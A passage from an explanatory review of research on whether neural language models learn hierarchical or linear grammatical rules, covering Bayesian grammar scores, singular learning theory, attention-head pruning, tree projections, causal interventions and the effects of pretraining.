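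On the 120 types, the context-free grammar fits worse than the regular one by 23 log units, but its prior is better by 252, so its overall score is better by 229. Almost all of the advantage in the prior comes from having fewer productions. Both priors come to just under 10 log units per production, and the regular grammar has 25 more productions.

On the 12 sentence types, the context-free grammar still beats the regular one by 17 log units, but the one-state grammar beats both. Its fit is 87 log units worse than the context-free grammar's, but its prior is 118 better. With so few sentence types, the better fit from capturing agreement doesn't make up for the more complex grammar it requires.

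Ahuja and colleagues then trained transformers as language models on 50,000 sentences from each set. Transformers trained on the 120 types made the main verb agree with its subject nearly every time. Those trained on the 12 types did so about 50% of the time, whereas the linear rule would give 0%. This fits the comparison, because a one-state grammar has no agreement rule, so its choice between *swim* and *swims* would not depend on any noun.

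A transformer could also get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence. Ahuja and colleagues therefore checked all the verbs in each sentence, including those in relative clauses. A first-noun rule gets every verb right in only 33% of the test sentences, and the transformers did substantially better.

### How much depends on the grammars and the counting

The context-free grammar's lead of 229 comes from handwritten grammars, and the regular one was longer than it needed to be. When Ahuja and colleagues merged redundant nonterminals automatically, the regular grammar's prior improved from −619 to −393, while the context-free grammar's improved only from −367 to −345. The lead shrank to 67. Merging also lowered the regular grammar's likelihood, so the context-free grammar became the better fit.

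On the 12 types, the search changed which grammar scored best. The merged context-free grammar scored −155 and the merged regular grammar −159, both ahead of the one-state grammar's −172. But the merged context-free grammar no longer enforced the hierarchical rule, because it also generated sentences in which the verb agrees with the nearest noun. A learner with this grammar would have reason to accept either verb ending, which explains the transformers' lack of preference at least as well as the one-state grammar does.

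Counting sentence types matters even more here than it did for Adam's data. The transformers saw each of the 120 types about 417 times, with different words, and each sentence added to their training error. The grammar scores include each type once. Repeating every type k times multiplies the log likelihoods by k but leaves the priors alone, so the hand-built context-free grammar's lead over the regular one becomes

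252 − 23k,

which is negative from k = 11 onwards. With 417 repetitions, the regular grammar would lead by more than 9,000 log units, and the memorised list would beat both. Merging redundant nonterminals would put the context-free grammar back ahead of the regular one, but not ahead of the list.

The transformers chose verbs well in new sentence types, which a learner that had only memorised a list would have no basis for doing. So if transformers do approximate a Bayesian learner, it must be one that gives little weight to repetition. Perfors and colleagues gave a reason why people might discount repetition, but it relies on a speaker's memory for stock phrases, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a transformer.

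Transformers also can't be discounting repetition completely. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the share of centre-embedded sentences affected which rule the networks learned. A score that counts each sentence type once can't explain this effect, because it gives a type the same weight whether it makes up 1% or 99% of the data.

### A correlation across two datasets

The grammar comparison was consistent with the transformers' behaviour on both datasets, but the larger dataset has ten times as many sentence types and includes relative clauses, which the smaller one lacks. Qin and colleagues found that networks trained on too few sentence shapes learn no general rule, and that centre embeddings favour the hierarchical rule. Either finding could explain the difference between 50% and nearly 100% without reference to how simple each grammar is.

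A more informative test would use an ambiguous training set on which the regular grammar, with its linear nearest-noun rule, has the highest posterior. If transformers prefer the simplest adequate grammar, they should follow the linear rule after training on that set. The regular grammar doesn't have the highest posterior on either of Ahuja and colleagues' datasets.

One of their additional experiments goes against the simplicity account. They trained transformers of different depths on the 12 types, and those with two layers followed the linear rule almost perfectly, while those with more than four had no preference. The grammar scores are the same for every network because they depend only on the sentences and the prior, so something about the shallow networks must have made them favor the linear rule. The scores also can't explain why different random seeds sometimes lead to different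 rules.

Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation, and say that it concerns what an ideal learner would conclude, not whether transformers contain a grammar or how they would find one. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) go further in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics of their view that language models can inform linguistics. They cite the study as a case of networks reaching the hierarchical rule in a way that reflects Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. That hypothesis is reasonable, but there is still little evidence for it.

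### Simple in which language?

Even if the correlation were perfect, the prior would still be a problem, because it measures the length of a grammar in one particular notation. Ahuja and colleagues repeated their comparison with the parameter of the geometric distribution varied from 0.01 to 0.99, rather than fixed at 0.5, and the context-free grammar always scored better than the regular one on the 120 types. Varying the parameter changes the penalty for each extra symbol, but every version still measures the length of grammars written as lists of productions.

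Which rule is simpler can depend on the notation. If one programming language had a built-in command for finding the first auxiliary and another had one for finding the main clause, each question rule would take one short line in one language and a long program in the other. In a 1980 passage that Perfors and colleagues quote, Chomsky proposed that people's mental notation for grammar has no way to express "leftmost", so a rule about phrases is more elementary for them, though it wouldn't be for every possible learner.

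The choice of notation usually matters less as data accumulate, because translating from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed length, that of the translator, which enough evidence will outweigh. But if two rules give the same predictions for every training example, their likelihoods are equal, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. The notation can then still determine which rule is favored, however many ambiguous sentences the learner sees.

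A neural network's architecture is the closest thing it has to a notation. DuSell and Cotterell write that simplicity is "always relative to the learner's parameterization", meaning the way the learner's adjustable numbers determine what it does. Their stacks gave the network an easier way to represent nested phrases, while the question data stayed the same.

### Simplicity measured in weights

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, offers a way to measure simplicity in the network itself. Roughly, a solution is simple if many nearby weight settings work almost as well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to show when a Bayesian learner would choose a simple solution over a more accurate one. They write about an AI system that learns a simplified version of the behaviour its designers intended, but the mathematics applies to any two solutions.

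Take a region U of possible weights around a solution u. After n training examples, the posterior probability of the region is proportional to

Zₙ(U) = ∫ exp(−n·ℓₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over all weights w in the region, ℓₙ(w) is the average error on the examples, and φ(w) is the prior. A region can have a high posterior because its best weights have a very low error or because it contains a great many weights with a fairly low error. When n is large,

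−log Zₙ(U) ≈ n·ℓ(u) + λ(u)·log n.

The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. It describes how fast the set of acceptable weights shrinks as the allowed error falls. If a model has two weights, x and y, and its error exceeds the minimum by x² + y², the weights with excess error below ε form a disc. Its area is πε, which is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1. If the excess error is only x², the acceptable weights form a strip whose width is proportional to ε^½, so λ = ½. The second solution is simpler because y can vary without changing the error. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on weights whose excess error is below about 1/n, and these make up a share of all weights proportional to n^(−λ). The logarithm of that share gives the second term of the formula.

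For a rival solution v in a region V, subtracting one formula from the other gives the log-odds:

log [pₙ(U) / pₙ(V)] ≈ n·(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u))·log n.

Let u be the simpler solution. If u and v have the same error, as they can on an ambiguous training set, the first term is zero. The second term is positive and grows with n. If λ is larger by 10 for v than for u, the log-odds in favour of u are 69 after a thousand examples and 138 after a million. Adding ambiguous examples therefore strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. The odds between two fixed rules would stay constant, but a network also has to set its weights more precisely as data accumulate, and the complex solution requires more of this precise setting.

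Now suppose v fits slightly better, with an average error 0.001 lower, and λ still differs by 10.

| Examples (n) | Fit term | Complexity term | Log-odds for the simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1 | +69 | +68 |
| 50,000 | −50 | +108 | +58 |
| 117,000 | −117 | +117 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,000 | +138 | −862 |

The better-fitting solution overtakes the simpler one at about 117,000 examples. An error gap of this size could arise if one example in a thousand were disambiguating and the wrong rule lost one log unit on each. About 117 disambiguating examples would then overcome the preference for simplicity. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so these figures illustrate the trade-off and do not predict any real training run.

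Singular learning theory does not determine whether u is the linear rule or the hierarchical one. That depends on the value of λ for networks that follow each rule, and neither Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues nor Ahuja and colleagues measured it. A network might need more finely tuned weights to implement a short grammar than a long one.

The theory also differs from actual training. A Bayesian learner considers all possible weights at once. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, follows a single path from a random starting point and may not end up in the most probable region. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this but point to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to work out a linear relationship from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a memorised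 one with a higher λ. This change over training steps resembled what the formula predicts as the number of examples grows.

In that experiment the simpler solution came first, but in structural grokking the hierarchical rule comes last. If both cases work the same way, the hierarchical rule is the more complex solution, and networks adopt it late because it fits the training data slightly better, perhaps by helping to predict other words in the sentence. That would contradict the idea that they adopt it because it's simple. But the hierarchical rule could also be simple and slow to learn, which is how some researchers explain ordinary grokking. In-distribution accuracy doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because a network's error can keep falling after its accuracy reaches 100%. Measuring both the training error and λ before and after the switch would be more informative.

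### Sensitivity to changes in the input

Another measure of simplicity, sensitivity, depends only on a network's behaviour, not on grammars or weights. A function's sensitivity is the number of positions in the input where changing a single symbol would change the output, averaged over inputs. For a string of 20 zeros and ones, "output the first digit" has a sensitivity of 1, since no other digit matters. "Say whether the number of ones is odd" has a sensitivity of 20, since changing any digit changes the answer.

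In 2023, Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of low sensitivity. Trained transformers and LSTMs both learned such functions first, and the transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did. In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin gave a mathematical reason by proving that transformers whose output depends on many parts of the input occupy isolated points in the space of weights, where small changes to the weights spoil the solution. This is close to what singular learning theory means by a complex solution, so sensitivity and that theory's measure of complexity may partly agree.

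Low sensitivity would help explain why networks learn a single rule rather than one of the many patchworks that also fit an ambiguous training set. Suppose a patchwork fronts the main auxiliary when the subject is *walrus* and the first auxiliary when it is *yak*. Replacing *walrus* with *yak* can then change the first word of the question, but it never does under the hierarchical rule or the linear rule.

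Sensitivity is less useful for choosing between the linear and hierarchical rules. If one word in *My walrus who doesn't sing does move* is replaced with another of the same kind, the first word of the corresponding question changes under the linear rule only if the replaced word is *doesn't*, and under the hierarchical rule only if it is *does*. The first word of the question depends on exactly one word under each rule, so the rules are equally sensitive. The same is true of agreement, where one noun determines the verb's ending under either rule.

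When the change is an inserted clause, however, the hierarchical rule is the less sensitive of the two. Adding *who doesn't sing* after *walrus* in *My walrus does move* changes the first word of the linear rule's question from *Does* to *Doesn't*, while the hierarchical rule's question still starts with *Does*. Sensitivity therefore has its own version of the notation problem, because someone has to decide which changes to the input count as small.

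## Does a trained model contain one rule or both?

A transformer trained on ambiguous questions can contain the parts needed for both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained language model that fronted the main auxiliary in 30% of the withheld questions. Without changing any weights, they could make it do so always or never, depending on which attention heads they switched off. It is less clear whether such a model stores two separate rules or one set of parts that can produce either.

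### Switching off attention heads

The model had six layers with eight attention heads each, or 48 heads in all. Ahuja and colleagues gave each head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. A gate at 1 leaves the head as it was, and a gate at 0 removes it. They then froze the model's weights and trained only the gates, to minimise

error on the question's first word + λ × number of open gates.

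The second term is a sparsity penalty. It adds λ to the total for each open gate, so a head is worth keeping only if it reduces the error by more than λ. The number of open gates changes in whole steps and therefore provides no useful gradient for training, so the method treats each gate as random and adjusts the probability that it is open. By the end, every gate is fully open or fully closed. Researchers call this process pruning and the remaining part of the model a subnetwork.

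The subnetwork that pruning finds depends on the examples that count towards the error. Ahuja and colleagues tried three targets on a model saved after 15,000 training steps:

| Examples used for pruning | What pruning aims for | Score on the generalisation set |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 30% |
| The ambiguous training set | Right answers with fewer heads | 23% |
| 100 examples from the generalisation set | Right answers on the withheld type of question | 100% |
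| The training set and 100 examples from the generalisation set | Right answers on the training set, wrong ones on the withheld type | 0% |

Pruning on the training set alone removed about 80% of the heads without lowering in-distribution accuracy. The subnetwork that scored 0% on the generalisation set still got every in-distribution question right, as a model using the linear rule would.

Pruning parts of a model can improve it. A plausible explanation is that some heads raise the probability of the main auxiliary while others raise that of the first auxiliary. The full model's answer would then depend on which group has more influence, and pruning can remove most of one group's influence.

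### Both rules, early and late

Ahuja and colleagues saved the model every 1,000 steps and pruned each copy in all three ways. They first found a linear subnetwork at about 6,000 steps. A hierarchical subnetwork with a perfect score appeared at about 9,000 steps, when the full model still scored only 5%. In the first third of training, the search for a linear subnetwork sometimes failed. After that, pruning found both kinds of subnetwork through the end of training, even though the full model was by then mostly following the hierarchical rule. The results on tense reinflection and the simpler agreement task were similar.

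So in structural grokking, the hierarchical rule is already in the model before the full model adopts it. In Murty and colleagues' runs on the same questions, the training error had levelled off by about 10,000 steps. Both rules may therefore be present by then, and the rest of training may slowly shift the balance between them.

The cause of the shift is unknown. If the hierarchical rule fits the training data better, the advantage must be small, because Murty and colleagues found that networks of every depth ended with about the same training error, including depths at which they rarely learned the hierarchical rule.

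### When the data favours one rule

If a model keeps both rules because both fit its training data, then training it on data that fits only one rule should leave it with only that rule. Ahuja and colleagues tested this by adding 10,000 questions for which the two rules give different results, all formed by the hierarchical rule, to the usual 100,000 examples. The full model generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps, and pruning no longer uncovered a subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

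A search can fail to find a subnetwork that exists, so they tried 128 combinations of the penalty, the learning rate and the number of pruning steps. No subnetwork scored below about 25% on the generalisation set, which is the level of guessing.

They also ran the reverse experiment, adding 10,000 questions formed by the linear rule. The full model's accuracy on the generalisation set settled at 0%, and pruning found no subnetwork that was accurate on both test sets. Pruning later in training found some subnetworks that did better on the withheld questions, but these got most ordinary questions wrong, so they had not learned the hierarchical rule in any useful sense.

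These results count against the idea that a network must learn the linear rule first and build the hierarchical rule on top of it. When trained on disambiguating data, the model learned the hierarchical rule, and the search never found a linear subnetwork in it.

### Does pruning find a rule or build one?

Pruning towards a target is a kind of training, and the search for a hierarchical subnetwork uses 100 disambiguating examples that were not in the model's training data. The hierarchical rule might therefore come from the pruning rather than from the model.

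Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a large enough transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a close approximation of any given smaller transformer, which can be uncovered by setting some of the random weights to zero. The random transformer needs four times as many layers as the smaller one and must be somewhat wider. Because the random transformer has learned nothing, the smaller model's behaviour comes entirely from the choice of which weights to remove.

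The theorem is about removing individual weights, though, and Ahuja and colleagues could only remove whole heads. Their model has 18 million weights but just 48 heads. Forty-eight yes-or-no choices cannot store the answers to 10,000 questions, so a subnetwork that gets all of them right must rely on something the model learned in training.

Ahuja and colleagues also pruned networks with random weights, and pruning failed for all three targets. This shows that the gates cannot create either rule from random weights, but it is a weak test of whether they can create one in a trained network. A trained network, unlike a random one, can already form questions and tends to begin them with one of the statement's two auxiliaries, so pruning might only have to change which one it chooses.

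The models trained with disambiguating questions are a better control. They could form questions too, and pruning used the same 48 gates, but it could not make them follow the rule that their training data contradicted. If pruning could easily make a competent model follow either rule, it should have succeeded here.

Another weakness of the evidence for the linear subnetwork is that pruning for wrong answers on the withheld questions doesn't specify which wrong answer to give. For *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, the linear rule gives *Doesn't*, but a subnetwork that began the question with *Do* would also score 0%. The tense reinflection experiment is more convincing because Ahuja and colleagues rewarded the linear rule's answers, after finding that maximising the error made pruning unstable, and found a subnetwork that gave them.

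Models with 4 or 16 heads per layer gave the same result as those with 8, but in models with one head per layer, pruning generally found neither subnetwork. Those models had still learned something useful, since they averaged about 70% on the generalisation set, compared with 60% for models with four heads per layer. They have only six heads in all, which allows 64 possible subnetworks, compared with about 281 trillion for the 48 heads of a model with eight per layer. Perhaps a single head contributes to both rules, and turning whole heads on or off cannot separate them. Ahuja and colleagues leave the question open.

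### Shared parts

Two subnetworks can share heads, so finding both does not show that the model contains two separate mechanisms. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) tested for separate mechanisms in BERT, after further training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary examples by answering yes whenever the sentences share most of their words. That shortcut fails when the first sentence is *The doctor advised the president* and the second is *The president advised the doctor*.

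BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early, and its accuracy on the tricky ones rose much later, as in structural grokking. One explanation of grokking, which William Merrill and colleagues had supported with a small algorithmic task, is that separate subnetworks compete until one dominates. If this is right, the subnetworks should share few parts. The model's effective size, meaning the size of the smallest subnetwork that performs about as well as the full model, should also shrink when a compact general solution replaces a larger one.

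Bhaskar and colleagues found the opposite on both points. They pruned BERT 12 times at each of two levels of sparsity, with a different random seed each time. Nine of its 144 attention heads survived in every subnetwork, including those that failed on nearly all the tricky examples. If pruning had kept heads at random, almost certainly no head would have survived in every subnetwork. The effective size for the tricky examples also grew sharply as the model started to get them right.

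Four of the nine heads attended to words that appeared in both sentences, which is the information the shortcut uses. But removing three of the nine heads lowered accuracy on sentences like the doctor and president pair from 87% to 4%, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model first learns simple features, such as word overlap, and later adds heads that use those features to reach better answers. Removing the shortcut heads therefore wouldn't fix such a model.

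This contradicts Ahuja and colleagues' results less directly than it might seem to. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned BERT to reproduce the full model's answers on ordinary examples, so they never searched for the subnetwork that generalised best. BERT had also learned a lot about language before it was trained on the task. But Bhaskar and colleagues' findings suggest a different reading of the two question rules, in which the rules might differ only in a few heads that influence which auxiliary the network picks. Under either rule, the network has to find the auxiliaries and put one of them at the front, and it could use the same heads for much of that work.

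Inspecting attention heads one at a time is unlikely to show whether a model contains one rule or both. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict closing brackets, which a model can do by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. The transformers were at least 97% accurate, but their attention usually didn't follow that pattern, and it varied widely from one random seed to the next. The researchers also proved that a transformer can solve the task while attending equally to every token so far.

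### Measuring how tree-like a computation is

Another approach is to test whether the network as a whole behaves as if it were combining words into phrases, without examining its individual parts. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, start from a property of tree-structured networks. When such a network combines *my* and *walrus*, the resulting list of numbers depends only on those two words. An ordinary transformer has no such restriction, but its lists for some groups of words may depend much less on the surrounding words than its lists for other groups.

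To measure this, they run the transformer on the whole sentence and add up its lists of numbers for the words in a group p. They call the result v(p). Then they run it again with attention restricted so that the words in the group cannot draw on words outside it, which gives ṽ(p). The distance d between the two is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero if they point in the same direction. The cost of a tree T is the total distance for all the phrases in it:

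cost(T) = Σ d(v(p), ṽ(p)).

The tree with the lowest cost is the transformer's tree projection. In practice, a program looks for it by repeatedly splitting the sentence at the best point. The tree-structuredness score is

average cost of a random tree − cost of the tree projection,

averaged over many sentences. Subtracting from the random average matters because a transformer that ignored context altogether would have a cost of zero for every tree. It would look perfectly tree-like without preferring any tree, and the subtraction gives it a score of zero.

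The sentence *my walrus giggles* has two possible trees, [[my walrus] giggles] and [my [walrus giggles]]. Both trees contain the single words and the whole sentence, so only the two-word groups matter. If the distance is 0.1 for *my walrus* and 0.5 for *walrus giggles*, the projection is the tree with *my walrus* as a phrase. The score is the average of the two distances minus the smaller one, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

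Murty and colleagues first tried the method on eight transformers that translated sentences or commands into another form. Seven became more tree-like during training. On two of the three tasks, their tree projections also moved closer to the correct phrase structure. Across training checkpoints, the tree-likeness score predicted accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts better than in-distribution accuracy did. The method does not need correct trees in principle, but the researchers used them to choose the layer where they started restricting attention.

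In Murty and colleagues' 2023 study of structural grokking, this score was highest for networks of the best depth. Neither the size of the weights nor how narrowly the heads focused their attention identified that depth. Because the score needs only sentences from the training set, an engineer could in principle use it to choose a depth without disambiguating examples. But they compared the score for only a few depths on each of two tasks, so the pattern could be partly luck. They also didn't show whether the score separates successful from unsuccessful seeds at the same depth.

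Networks at every depth, including those that failed to generalise, had tree projections close to the correct phrase structure. A network that fails to generalise can still have one, because a projection is only the best available tree, even if it describes the computation poorly. Suppose a second network has distances of 0.30 for *my walrus* and 0.32 for *walrus giggles*. Its projection is the same correct tree as before, but its score is only 0.01. A network can also keep track of phrases for some purposes, such as predicting the next word of a statement, and still choose an auxiliary by its position.

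The score also helps check whether sequence-to-sequence transformers, which did well on tense reinflection, had only learned to make the main verb agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues found that the score stayed low throughout training for these transformers but rose for the language models. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a word from the network's internal numbers. The probes identified grammatical categories such as "singular noun" with 99% accuracy in the language model but only 50% in the sequence-to-sequence model. Both results suggest that the sequence-to-sequence model was using a shortcut.

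A successful probe shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it. Probes can also miss gradual change. In Murty and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the accuracy of a probe trained to write out each sentence's phrase structure soon leveled off, while the tree projections kept improving. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether its output changes.

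### Changing the insides of larger models

In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) looked for separate hierarchical and linear mechanisms in six models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They wrote grammars based on English, Italian and Japanese. The hierarchical grammars produced ordinary sentences such as *a woman reads a chapter*. The linear ones followed rules that no human language is thought to have, such as reversing the word order or always inserting *doesn't* in a fixed position. Given ten labelled examples in its input, each model had to judge whether a new sentence followed the rule.

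They estimated how much each neuron, a single number in the output of one of a layer's components, contributed to the model's answer. The exact method is to replace a neuron's value with its value on a matching sentence that has the opposite answer, and see how the model's answer changes. Doing this for every neuron would take too long, so they approximated the change by multiplying the difference between the two values by the slope of the answer with respect to that neuron. They then compared the top 1% of neurons for each grammar.

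The hierarchical grammars shared many of these neurons with one another but few with the linear grammars. Removing the hierarchical neurons hurt judgements on the hierarchical grammars more than removing the same number of linear neurons did, and the reverse held for the linear grammars. Neurons that mattered for the hierarchical grammars also mattered when the researchers replaced the words with invented ones, so these neurons were not just responding to familiar or meaningful sentences.

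The overlap among the hierarchical grammars may instead come from how the researchers made the ungrammatical sentences. For all of these grammars, they swapped the last two words, which in English gives endings like *reads chapter a*. A set of neurons that detects a noun before its article would help with all of them. The linear rules are also nothing like "front the first auxiliary" or "agree with the nearest noun", so the study doesn't show whether large models contain those shortcuts.

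Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied real English grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights. They used 67 sets of sentence pairs, each testing one grammatical pattern, and selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Switching off these units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. Across models, the drop from switching off the selected units ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points.

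Agreement patterns, such as a verb matching its subject or *herself* matching a noun, shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with other kinds of agreement, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical patterns. This suggests that the models partly treat agreement as a single problem. It doesn't show which rule they use, because the nearest-noun rule could also rely on shared units.

In a filler-gap dependency, a word such as *who* stands in for a phrase missing later in the sentence. *I know who the man liked* can end there, while *I know that the man liked* needs an object such as *him*. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights handle seven constructions with this dependency in the same way. They did this by changing a single property inside a model and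 leaving the rest alone.

Let s be the model's list of numbers at some position in the sentence with *who*, and b the list at the same position in the sentence with *that*. The researchers replace b with

b + (s·a − b·a) a,

where a is a direction of length 1. If b measures 2 along this direction and s measures 5, the edited list measures 5 and is otherwise unchanged. Training adjusts only a, so that after the edit the model expects the sentence with *that* to end after *liked*. As with pruning, someone has optimised this edit to produce a particular result, so success on the construction used for training proves little by itself. The more telling test is whether the same direction works elsewhere.

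A direction learned from some constructions often worked on others too, such as *It was the boy that the man liked*. It had much less effect on two control tasks, including subject-verb agreement. It also worked less well when the training sentences had *who* and the test sentences had *what*, or the other way round, which standard accounts of the grammar don't predict.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, tracked how this mechanism developed in a much smaller model trained on 100 million words. They measured how far an edit shifted the log-odds between the two continuations. For questions with *who* or *what*, the shift was about 0.8 after a million words or word pieces, around 3 after 10 million, above 8 only after roughly 50 million, and 10.6 at the end of training. A shift of 8 multiplies the odds by about 3,000. Directions learned from questions also worked on sentences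 like *The author, the teacher liked*, and vice versa, but less well, with final shifts of 6.2 and 7.8 respectively. The constructions partly shared a mechanism, but it was still sensitive to the particular construction and words.

A mechanism shared across constructions is more general, but not necessarily hierarchical. In the one-clause sentences, the filler, subject and verb always come in the same order, so a rule like "if there is a filler near the start, expect no object after the verb" would carry over between constructions. Sentences with a second clause are a harder test, because the gap comes after the second verb. When Boguraev and colleagues tested directions learned from one-clause sentences on these longer sentences, the effect was strong up to the first subject, dropped at the first verb, and recovered only gradually towards the second verb.

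## Does earlier training on other text make models prefer hierarchical rules?

Earlier training on ordinary text usually makes a model much more likely to follow the hierarchical rule, even when the task examples fit both rules. The reason is less clear. The model might learn a general preference for hierarchical rules, or it might just learn how English questions and verbs work, since ordinary text contains examples that fit only the hierarchical rule.

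The experiments have two stages. In pretraining, a network trains on a large amount of text for no specific task, for example by filling in missing words. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a small ambiguous training set, such as statements paired with questions. Whatever the network learned in pretraining counts as part of its inductive bias in fine-tuning.

In 2020, McCoy and colleagues expected little from adding a pretraining task, because training on a second task had brought only modest gains in their experiments. They thought tree-structured networks were more promising. However, their experiments used small artificial tasks and did not test training on large amounts of real text.

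### Pretrained models on the question task

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, fine-tuned four large pretrained transformers on data that followed the standard design. T5 and BART had learned from English text, and mT5 and mBART are their multilingual versions. For comparison, the researchers trained small networks from random weights on the same data.

The table gives the share of withheld sentences in which each network put the right auxiliary (for questions) or the right noun (for passives) at the front. The scores for the pretrained models are averages throughout fine-tuning.

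| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |

When the small networks moved the wrong word to the front, they had nearly always followed the linear rule. Even mBART, the weakest of the pretrained models on English questions, scored above 90% at its best.

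The pretrained models were also much larger and deeper than the others, so the researchers randomized their weights and trained them on the task for up to 500 passes through the data. None ever scored above 50% on English questions. They did not follow the linear rule consistently either, perhaps because the training set was too small for networks of that size.

Fine-tuning penalised only errors in the output. So did training in the sequence-to-sequence experiments, where transformers without pretraining failed on questions. Pretraining can evidently make up for whatever that objective lacks. Predicting the statements did the same for Ahuja and colleagues' language models.

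### Which text, and which networks?

Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, studied which aspects of pretraining lead models to prefer hierarchical rules. They first fine-tuned versions of T5 that differed in size and shape but had all trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Larger models tended to do better. Judging by the slopes of fitted lines, adding weights as extra layers improved accuracy more than five times as much as adding them by lengthening the list of numbers that represents each word.

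They then pretrained their own models on either 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The two collections had about the same number of sentences. The table shows first-word accuracy on the withheld questions for networks that differed only in depth, counting encoder and decoder layers separately.

| Layers in each half | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
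| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 58% | 35% |
| 8 | 73% | 46% |
| 16 | 70% | 48% |

Speech to children also gave better results at every width tested. With larger collections, the eight-layer network needed about 100 million words of web text or the simplified edition of Wikipedia to get more than half of the questions right, but a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Passives were much easier, and 100 million words of either web text or ordinary Wikipedia brought accuracy close to 100%.

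The advantage of simple language could come from its small vocabulary, which means each word appears in many contexts, or from its short sentences. Mueller and Linzen did not separate the two. Accuracy fell from 67% to 60% when they added child-directed speech to 100 million words of web text. They suggested training on simple language first and harder text afterwards, but did not try it. They also pretrained each network only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained on child-directed speech failed to learn the hierarchical rule.

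### Detecting a feature and relying on it

A pretrained network may detect a grammatical feature but still base its answers on something else. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much pretraining a model needs to detect such features and how much it needs to rely on them. They studied RoBERTa, a transformer that, like BERT, learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained 12 copies on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the published RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion.

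Each fine-tuning task was to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in *-ing* and contained the word *the*, while sentences in the second class had neither. A network could therefore learn to sort by the main verb or by *the*. Each test sentence had only one of these features. The researchers built 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length or capital letters at the start of each word.

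They first checked that the networks could detect each feature when it was the only clue to the class. Most could, even after little pretraining, though two of the grammatical features required about 100 million words.

The ambiguous tasks required far more pretraining text. The 12 networks pretrained on up to a billion words mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the published RoBERTa regularly used the grammatical feature, and it still used the surface feature much of the time.

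The smaller amounts of pretraining also had an effect, but it showed only when the researchers replaced 10, 30 or 100 of every 10,000 training examples with disambiguating ones, which fitted only the grammatical rule. Networks pretrained on a billion words began to favour that rule somewhere between 10 and 30 such examples, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words between 30 and 100. Networks pretrained on a million words had not fully switched even at 100. Two networks can therefore appear to favour a shortcut equally when trained on fully ambiguous data, even though one needs far fewer disambiguating examples to switch to the grammatical rule.

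Thirty billion words is far more than the 5 million that were enough for questions in Mueller and Linzen's experiments, but the pretraining text and the competing rule also differed. Warstadt and colleagues' networks seldom relied on sentence length, even without disambiguating examples, but they strongly preferred capital letters to any grammatical feature. So there is no single amount of text after which a model prefers grammatical rules. Also, finding the main verb involves hierarchy, but some of the other grammatical features, such as irregular past tenses like *slept*, do not.

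### A bias, or knowledge of English?

A pretrained model might front the main auxiliary because it prefers structural rules, or because its pretraining text included questions like *Has the company that hasn't paid its staff closed?* In 2022, Mueller and colleagues looked for such evidence in a sample of 118.3 million English sentences from mT5's pretraining text. They searched for statements directly next to the matching question, with at least two different auxiliaries in each, and found 13 pairs. All 13 fitted both the linear rule and the hierarchical one.

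They then estimated how many disambiguating pairs the full pretraining text contained. About 0.45% of the sampled sentences had a relative clause on the subject and an auxiliary. If that proportion also holds for statements that have a matching question beside them, the share of disambiguating pairs is

(13 / 118,300,000) × 0.0045 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

mT5 saw perhaps 3.8 billion English sentences in pretraining, which gives about two disambiguating pairs in all.

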